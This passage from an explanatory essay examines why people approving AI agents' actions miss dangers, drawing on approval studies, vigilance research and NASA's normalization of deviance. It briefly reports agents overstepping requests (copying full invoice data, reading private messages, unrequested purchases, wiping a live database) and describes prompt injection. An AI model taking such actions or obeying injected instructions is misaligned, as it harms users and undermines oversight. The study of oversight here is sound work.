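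Some of the extra trust may have been justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3. In remarks published by the programmer Simon Willison in July 2026, a member of the Claude Code team recalled often telling the agent no and asking whether it had checked particular files. The team had delegated more as the models improved. The team makes the product, but its account fits the idea that users respond to better performance.

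### What approvers say about their own habits

Some users say that repeated success has made them less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

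One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike. "So after that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. This is a small example of description counteracting experience, although the stories included no probabilities.

People may not judge accurately how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues think the share who reported becoming less careful is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater access. Someone who skims requests to read files but studies requests to delete them may be using limited attention well.

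Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming experiment. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

Their experiment did not show the same pattern in behavior. Participants who reported more experience with AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. Programming skill seemed to matter more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of experience with agents.

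Mittal and colleagues link their results to the description-experience gap. They asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to read about different kinds of failure and rate how serious each one was from 1 to 5. Participants rated a failure about 0.6 points less serious if they had experienced it than if they only thought it could happen. They also said they would be more willing to keep delegating after a failure they had experienced.

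But the gambling experiments were about how much weight people gave a loss's probability, not how serious they thought the loss was. Participants who had experienced a failure may have learned that it was usually easy to fix, or those who had the worst failures may have stopped using agents. The study also did not measure how likely people thought a failure was or record what they approved.

### Unsafe approvals without a long record of success

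In two other experiments, people approved many unsafe actions even though they had not seen a long record of success. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that past successes have made someone careless. The experiments do not show whether experience changes how careful people are.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look safe unless you know what the agent did earlier. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary permission prompt gives the user little reason to refuse.

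Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Hossain and colleagues divided them into four groups, which saw different amounts of information.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
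| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though unsafe requests were as common as safe ones. They may have been paying attention but lacked the information they needed. This explanation is less convincing for Anthropic's testers, because the command in their prompt was clearly dangerous.

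Most of the improvement in the table came from giving people more information. The last two groups had the same facts, and the difference between them could have been due to chance.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. In the preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as trying to read private messages or buy an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

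One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything and 46% in the group with the AI reviewer.

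These percentages are not perfectly comparable, because people who chose "never" did not see prompts for those actions. But more of the unrequested actions also went ahead overall in the group with rules, about 60% compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The group with rules had also answered fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, so having more prompts to answer can't explain why it approved more.

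Before the simulated day began, participants said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In the group with rules, 56 of the prompts for unrequested actions concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. The session took about 11 minutes, so people can approve something they had earlier ruled out without first seeing a long record of success.

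## Is it the gap, or tiredness, habit and the difficulty of spotting rare things?

Nobody yet knows why approvers miss dangerous actions more often late in a session. Some may read a warning and give it too little weight, as we would expect from the description-experience gap. Others may never take it in, because they are tired, have stopped reading prompts that all look alike, or no longer expect to find anything dangerous. People may also decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Stating the risk more clearly might help those who underweight it, but it will do little for those who don't read the warning.

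### Fatigue

People get worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research by Norman Mackworth and others on this decline, and distinguishes it from trusting a machine too much. A tired approver would become less careful even if several earlier actions had gone badly, and would recover after a break.

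The classic experiments may exaggerate the problem for approvers. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, people in those experiments looked for brief signals, while a radiologist can study an image as long as needed. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a tired approver can reread it.

Having too little time can similarly impair the work of someone who isn't tired. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

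### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps appearing. An approver who sees the same warning with every plan may stop reading it, even when rested. The software practitioner who "stopped caring" because permission requests kept looking alike may be an example, but the interview doesn't show whether that person had stopped reading the requests or still read them and no longer worried.

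Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that a brief warning label worked as well as a permanent one, which suggests that a warning left on the screen doesn't quickly lose its effect. This is weak evidence about habit, because a permanent label is different from a prompt that interrupts someone 50 times. A better test would change the warning's appearance but not its wording. If people had stopped reading it out of habit, the new design should make them more careful for a while.

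### The low-prevalence effect

People searching for a target tend to miss it more often when it seldom appears. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported it in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their study missed 7% of targets when a target appeared half the time and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time.

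Researchers explain the effect with two measures: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets are rare, people could become worse at telling them from everything else, or they could require more evidence before reporting one.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. So someone who misses a rare target may have been able to recognize it but needed more evidence before reporting it.

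A stricter criterion can be reasonable, because a suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm when real dangers are rare. The earlier example of a plan with a 0.5% chance of failure shows how strict it should be. Bayes' rule gives the odds of failure after someone has looked at the plan:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the plan's appearance is among plans that fail than among plans that succeed. The odds of failure start at 1 to 199. A check costs 1 unit and a failure costs 400, so checking is worthwhile when the odds of failure are above 1 to 399. The approver should skip the check only if the plan's appearance is at least twice as common among plans that succeed as among plans that fail, so someone who checks only the plans that look alarming has set the criterion for checking too high.

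Feedback makes the low-prevalence effect larger. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who approve permission prompts get similar feedback, since they usually see the result within seconds. They get much less feedback on plans whose faults take weeks to appear, so the effect may be weaker for those plans.

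The size of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Some misses in simple laboratory tasks also happen because people press "absent" too quickly, and they correct the mistake if given the chance.

Most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than many serious failures occur. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for illegal items and found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

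Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to a hospital's normal breast cancer screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in the later session, where half the cases were positive.

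Many people who miss a rare target never look at it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that people who expect to find nothing may stop searching early. An approver who reads the first line of a long command and overlooks a deletion in the fourth makes the same kind of mistake. This isn't underweighting, because the approver never weighed the danger.

### Wandering minds

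A recent experiment suggests that the low-prevalence effect may be largely a matter of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search for a T among L shapes 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. The analysis covered 60 people.

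People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. A statistical model that included mind wandering predicted misses no better when it also included how often targets appeared. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too, because the models often performed about equally well and many earlier studies suggest such an effect.

Some of the reported mind wandering may also have been a result of missing the target. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on trials that contained a target, but there was no clear difference on trials without one, even though participants couldn't know in advance which kind of trial was coming. Perhaps finding a T made people more likely to say that they had been paying attention.

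If the finding holds up, fatigue will be hard to separate from the low-prevalence effect, because long runs of harmless prompts would both make an approver's mind wander and make danger seem unlikely.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and missing its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

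Complacency usually involves believing a system is more reliable than it is. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. The description-experience gap can occur without such a belief. The students in Barron and Yechiam's experiment overestimated the chance of a loss and took the gamble anyway. Asking approvers how likely they think a failure is could therefore help distinguish complacency from the gap.

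It is less clear how quickly trust responds to failures. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which an automated system became more or less reliable over time. Its initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes. An approver whose agent worked well for the first month might be slow to notice it getting worse.

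Complacency and fatigue can also occur together. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people using imperfect decision tools are least likely to catch an error when the tool has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

### When checking seldom pays

An approver could be alert, read every warning, believe the stated risk and still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more likely as AI improves. They conclude that the rarer an AI system's errors are, the more an employer must pay people to keep looking for them, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (summarized in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

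Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, develop a more general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. Suppose the AI system makes an error with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is then correct with probability:

1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can't observe effort, so it pays the worker an amount R for each correct answer. Extra effort increases this pay only when the AI system has made an error. Effort also has a cost, c(e). The worker will keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

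R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how fast the chance of catching an error rises with effort, and c′(e) is how fast the cost of effort rises. If p falls by half, R has to double to keep effort the same. In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so R = e/p. To get a worker to catch half of all errors, the employer must pay 5 units per correct answer if the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, and 100 units if it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

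Yin and colleagues prove that no payment based only on answer accuracy avoids the problem. More complicated schemes might slow the rise in cost, but the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer. A firm may therefore give up on careful review. According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the firm might delay using the AI system, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

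The argument depends on who bears the loss when a plan fails. In the earlier example, checking a plan costs 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 2, so an approver who bears the whole loss should check. An employee who bears a tenth of the loss saves an average of only 0.2 units by checking, which is less than the check costs, so they have a financial reason to skip it. Checking is worthwhile for the employee only if they bear more than half of the loss.

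Experiments that paid people more for accuracy have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for people rating answers with AI help did not significantly improve their overall accuracy or reduce their reliance on the AI when it was wrong. A bonus did seem to help people working without AI on harder examples. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that incentives that changed with the task improved the joint performance of people and AI, but the work became more mentally demanding and people completed fewer tasks.

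*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, so at least some misses must depend on what people think is worth looking for.

### What each account predicts

The table shows how an approver's care would change under each account, where "care" means how often the approver checks a plan or catches a dangerous action. Most entries are inferences from these accounts, which few studies have tested on people approving AI actions.

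| Account | After a rest | After one visible failure | When the risk is stated prominently | When the approver has only read about past successes | When failures become more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweighting from experience | Little change | More care, perhaps after a delay, then less | Somewhat more care | Little loss of care | More care |
| Fatigue | Recovery | More care briefly, if at all | Little change | No loss of care | Still declines with time |
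| Habituation | Partial recovery | More care briefly | More care until the warning becomes familiar | No loss of care | Little change if prompts look the same |
| Low-prevalence effect | Little change | Slightly more care | Less care if the figure is lower than expected | Less care if danger now seems rarer | More dangers caught, more false alarms |
| Automation complacency | Little change | More care until trust returns | More care if trust falls | Less care if trust rises | More care, perhaps slowly |
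| Effort seldom pays | Little change | More care if the risk now seems higher | Depends on what the approver expected | Same as after watching them | More care |

Comparing people who read about past successes with people who watched them separates underweighting from the economic account especially well. A person who trusts a report of 200 successful plans learns as much about the failure rate from it as from watching the plans succeed. Someone who is calculating whether to check, or correctly updating a risk estimate, should therefore respond the same way to both. If watching makes people less careful than reading does, experience must have some further effect.

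A fall in detection over a session does little to show which of the six accounts is right, because any of them could explain it. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but by then they had worked longer, seen more similar prompts, found few dangers, watched the agent succeed many times and gained little from checking.

Tiredness during a session can't easily explain why people with hundreds of sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission more often than newer users do. It also can't explain why the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects in the second half, after seeing how they had done in the first.

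### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would give everyone the same amount of work but different experience of the results. Suppose each participant spends an hour reviewing 200 short plans and then decides on one more. A third see each of the 200 plans succeed. Another third see the results of only ten plans, all successful, and learn about the rest after the study. The remaining third also see only ten, but just before the last decision they read that all 200 plans succeeded.

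The researchers would vary the stated risk separately. Half of each group would read that the last plan has a 0.5% chance of failure, based on 10 failures in 2,000 trials, and the other half would read that it has a 0.1% chance, based on 10 failures in 10,000. As in the earlier example, participants would lose 400 points for a failure and 1 point for a check. Checking would be worthwhile at 0.5% but not at 0.1%, where it would prevent an average loss of only 0.4 points. Seeing 200 successes is not enough evidence to change either answer.

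Several details would limit the other explanations:

- The last plan would contain no visible sign of danger. Participants would have nothing to search for, so the low-prevalence effect could not explain why they skipped the check.
- The warning would appear for the first time with that plan, before anyone could get used to it.
- Half the people in each group would take a ten-minute break first. A difference between those who rested and those who didn't would show the effect of fatigue.
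- Participants would bear the full cost of a failure, so they could not save effort at someone else's expense.

Researchers would need to measure reading, belief and approval separately. They could hide the stated risk until the participant clicked to reveal it, and later ask what it was. They could also ask how likely the participant thought a failure was, but only after the decision, because the question might make people more careful. Dewis and colleagues suspect that their own questions about mind wandering had a similar effect.

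Including a visibly dangerous step in a few final plans would test whether people notice it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends planting known errors in an agent's work to find out whether the person overseeing it still notices them.

The study would need to be large. Suppose the higher stated risk leads an extra 30% of participants to buy a check among those who saw ten results, but only an extra 15% among those who saw 200. If each person made one decision, researchers would need up to 350 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

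The clearest evidence of underweighting would come from people who watched 200 successes, remembered the 0.5% figure and believed it, but bought fewer checks than people who had only read about the successes. If they remembered the figure but thought the real risk was much lower, complacency would be a better explanation. If they couldn't remember it, they may never have taken it in.

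## How does the normalization of deviance fit?

The normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to treat departures from its standards as acceptable. As with the description-experience gap, people become more willing to take a risk that has repeatedly done no harm. But normalization is about what a group agrees to accept, and the group notices warning signs and explains them away. An approver working alone can underweight a rare failure without having seen any warning signs.

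The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Her account helps explain how a whole team, including people who have just joined it, can stop taking a risk seriously, which the gambling experiments don't cover.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

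Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets came in sections, with two rubber O-rings at each joint, one a backup for the other, to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

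| Flight | What engineers found afterward | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | Approved the next flight, accepting that more erosion was possible |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed a primary ring and heat had affected the backup | Judged the condition acceptable |
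| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal | Restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row |

The reasoning in 1984 was that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and that a ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. The ring damaged in April 1985 lost far more than either amount, and more than twice the 0.070-inch maximum calculated with a newer model.

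The backup ring also made the damage seem less serious than it was. Tests showed that a joint could open too far for the backup ring to seal it. NASA officially stopped counting the ring as a reliable backup in December 1982 because of those tests, but managers at NASA and Thiokol continued to rely on it.

### Why Vaughan rejected the idea of reckless managers

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger. But she found from records in the National Archives that NASA had a clear process for making decisions and consistently followed it. Engineers couldn't examine the O-rings during a flight, so they studied the damage afterward, tried a fix and flew again. The fixes seemed to work because the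 shuttle kept returning.

According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, she concluded that the managers launched because they were following the organization's norms, and that they broke no rules and did not gamble with lives they knew to be at risk. The waivers fit this account, since a waiver is a formal way to set a requirement aside.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage didn't look alarming at the time. After a flight with damage, the next flights often had little or none, which suggested that engineers had solved the problem. Some incidents happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected them to recur. As damage became common, engineers began to see it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

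Production pressure made it harder to stop and investigate, because NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule to secure funding from Congress. It halted flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but didn't take the time to study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Each level of the organization also had only part of the information, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy and which can happen without anyone hiding bad news. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for engineering analysis, so they tended to accept the teams' conclusions. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage raised cold weather as a concern. By the top-level review, it had become a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not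 know the recent history of O-ring problems or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

A stated risk can lose its most useful detail in the same way. If an engineer writes that an AI agent's plans are dangerous when they change live data, and a manager shortens this to "some risk of errors", the approver won't know which plans to check.

Some people doubted that the boosters were safe, which is consistent with Vaughan's account. The commission quotes an October 1985 report by Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, that began with the word "HELP!" and complained of delays in fixing the seals. Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had solved the problem. The commission asked another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, why he had recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system while work on it continued. He answered, "Because I was asked to do it."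 This evidence shows that some people recognized the danger and couldn't stop the launches, but not that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

### The same pattern 17 years later

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls being astonished when the shuttle program manager said of earlier foam strikes, "We were comfortable with it."

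The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, but after the first one did no serious harm, engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate them and came to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem. When an unusually large piece of foam hit part of a booster in October 2002, managers gave the incident a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

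NASA had transferred or retired the managers it held responsible for Challenger, so personal experience of safe O-ring flights can't explain what happened with the foam. A group's habits and incentives can outlast its members. However, Vaughan worked for the Columbia board and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's agreement with her theory doesn't independently confirm it.

### What 24 safe flights could show

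In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the Challenger commission, reports that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle launches without a loss. The chance of such a record was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated. The record was only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate, so it was very weak evidence about which estimate was right.

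Other evidence favored the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. With special care, he thought, the figure might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that rockets carrying people were different.

The O-ring damage was evidence too, and Feynman objected to how NASA interpreted it. In one case, gas had burned a third of the way through the ring's radius. Because a ring in tests failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but engineers didn't design the beam to crack, so the crack is a sign that something is wrong. Unless they know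 why the beam cracked, they can't be confident that the next crack will stop at a third.

Feynman found a similar change of standards for the main engines. One rule had limited a part's running time to half the time that two test samples had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the margin. Officials then argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke completely.

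### The flights that nobody counted

The successful flights contained important information about temperature, but NASA and Thiokol left most of them out of the comparison. The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern.

The commission added the undamaged flights and got a very different result. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The temperature at Challenger's joints was 31°F, far below that of any earlier flight. A 1989 statistical reanalysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also found a strong effect of temperature.

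One other change could have distorted the comparison. From February 1984, technicians tested the seals with air at a higher pressure, which may have blown holes in the protective putty and let more hot gas through. All four cold flights came after this change, but even among the 15 flights from then on, the chance of the same pattern would be only about 1 in 90.

An approver can make the same mistake by studying only the plans that went wrong. If five of an agent's failures involved large files, the approver may think file size matters, unaware that almost all of the agent's successful plans involved large files too.

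### Do people treat a lucky escape as a success?

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious failure but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to judge near misses as successes. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager about as highly when the manager's decisions had led to a near miss as when they had led to a success, and lower when they had led to a failure.

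Near misses also affected people's own decisions. In later experiments, students made daily decisions about operating a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and their pay depended on the results. In one experiment, both groups saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information took more risk. They seemed to feel safer, though they did not necessarily think damage was less likely.

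This resembles Barron and Yechiam's finding that people can overestimate a loss and still take the gamble. But the students who took more risk had only read about the near misses, so personal experience can't be the whole explanation. A report that an agent "made an error, but no data was lost" might make an approver less careful even if the approver wasn't there.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015) studied the same effect with a hurricane threat in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. People who read about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past or people who read about a near miss with obvious bad effects. The groups did not differ in their general willingness to take risks, but people who read about the harmless near miss were more optimistic, which helped account for their choices.

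How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, but researchers found no evidence that this made people there less willing to evacuate for the second. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) call experience with hazards a "mixed blessing" in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, because it sometimes leads people to protect themselves.

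### What a near miss should do to the estimate

A near miss can be evidence that a system tolerates mistakes, but it also shows that mistakes happen. Suppose an AI agent that deletes the contents of folders chose the wrong folder in 5 out of 100 plans in earlier tests, and the approver knows that one folder in ten contains files with no backup. The risk of a serious loss is therefore 5% × 10%, or 0.5% per plan.

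Suppose the approver watches 100 more plans, and none causes a serious loss. If the agent never chose the wrong folder in those plans, the combined record is 5 mistakes in 200 plans, and the estimated risk falls to 0.25%. If it chose the wrong folder 15 times but happened to delete nothing important, the combined record is 20 mistakes in 200 plans, and the estimated risk rises to 1%.

An approver who records only whether each plan caused a loss would treat these two histories as identical, although the risk in the second is four times as high. In the earlier example, where checking is worthwhile above a risk of 0.25%, the first history puts the risk right at that threshold, while the second makes checking more important than before.

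### How normalization differs from the gap

The table compares the two ideas.

| | Description-experience gap | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behavior it describes | One person's choices | A group's standards |
| What people have seen | Mostly or only good outcomes | Good outcomes along with warning signs |
| What changes | How much a rare event influences a choice | What the group considers acceptable |
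| What people believe | They may estimate the risk correctly or too high | They come to believe the risk is acceptable |
| Effect on newcomers | Little until they gain experience | They adopt the group's standard |
| Deadlines and hierarchy | Not necessary | Important causes |

Newcomers' behavior can help distinguish the effect of experience from the normalization of deviance. Suppose a new employee joins a team that has stopped checking an agent's plans, and reads that 0.5% of them fail. If experience makes people careless, the employee should check often at first and less often after weeks of successes. If the team has normalized skipping the check, the employee may skip it from the first day. Vaughan describes newcomers who object to a practice but accept it after learning that "this is the way we do it here."

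The two processes can also reinforce each other. Several approvers might each stop checking because the plans they approved have succeeded, until not checking becomes the team's usual practice. Once the team counts near misses as successes, its members have fewer bad memories to make them cautious. In the earlier example, an approver who recalls ten of 300 plans at random has only about a 3% chance of recalling the one failure. If 15 of the other plans were near misses that the approver had found worrying, the chance of recalling at least one worrying plan would be about 43%.

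The comparison with NASA has limits. Teams of engineers spent weeks discussing O-ring damage in formal reviews, while a person may answer a permission prompt in a few seconds and never discuss it with anyone. The damage also clearly violated NASA's written specifications, whereas many people who use AI agents have no written standard. An agent's work may also contain no visible warning before it fails.

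### Is normalization only visible in hindsight?

Feynman compared the shuttle launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is no reason to expect to survive the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight. People who play Russian roulette know they may be about to die, while NASA's managers considered one flight at a time and thought they were dealing with minor damage.

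The concept of normalization faces a similar objection. Investigators know which warning sign mattered because they are looking back after a disaster, but the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most didn't lead to the loss of a shuttle. Studies that start with disasters can't show how often organizations relax a standard without harm, or how often the original standard was too strict. Vaughan also acknowledges that looking back after Columbia draws attention away from the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented.

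A fairer way to judge the decisions is to ask whether people at the time understood why the damage occurred and whether their predictions had been accurate. NASA did badly on both counts well before January 1986. The April 1985 damage was more than twice the predicted maximum, and nobody had compared temperatures across all the flights. This was enough to show that NASA's margin of safety was unreliable, even without knowing that Challenger would be lost.

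An approver can ask the same questions about a change in practice. It may be reasonable to stop checking a kind of plan if tests show that an earlier fault is gone. But if the only reason to stop is that the fault has done no damage so far, the approver is repeating NASA's mistake.

### Rehberger's argument about AI agents

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applies Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red). His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a web page. He argues that companies should treat language models as untrustworthy and put safeguards such as access checks between a model's output and anything it could damage.

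Rehberger says companies increasingly let agents take important actions based on unreliable output. This usually goes well, so they relax their safeguards or drop human oversight. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Competition and the wish to save money encourage temporary shortcuts, which then become normal. He also points out that vendors promote agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers.

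In a response also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines. The laboratory findings give some reason for his concern. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks, but most companies know about them only from description, and in their own experience agents work normally.

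Rehberger's essay gives examples, including agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a live database, but no measurements of whether companies' standards have fallen. In some cases, they may not have fallen at all. NASA departed from its own specifications, but a company that never required access checks had no such rule to break. Vaughan's concept doesn't explain why that company's security may be poor.

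### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Settings data give some evidence of how much people let AI agents do without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

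Most of the standing rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. It considers the two essentially equivalent, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. Some users may not have realized this. A programmer tired of approving routine tests could have allowed all Python programs without meaning to allow deletions.

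The growth in these rules doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful. A rule stays in a settings file until someone removes it, so the share of users who have one can increase simply because they have used the product longer.

The figures also don't show that users were normalizing deviance, which would require a standard that users or their employers had accepted and warning signs that they explained away. Claude Code offers an option to bypass the checks, so using it isn't a violation in itself, though it would be at a company whose policy requires a person to review every command.

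For some users, a standing rule may be sensible delegation. If an agent works on a copy of a project with no access to live data, a mistake does little harm, and reviewing each command may not be worth the time. The same rule is much harder to justify when the agent can reach a customer database. Anthropic doesn't report how many users with broad rules were in each situation.

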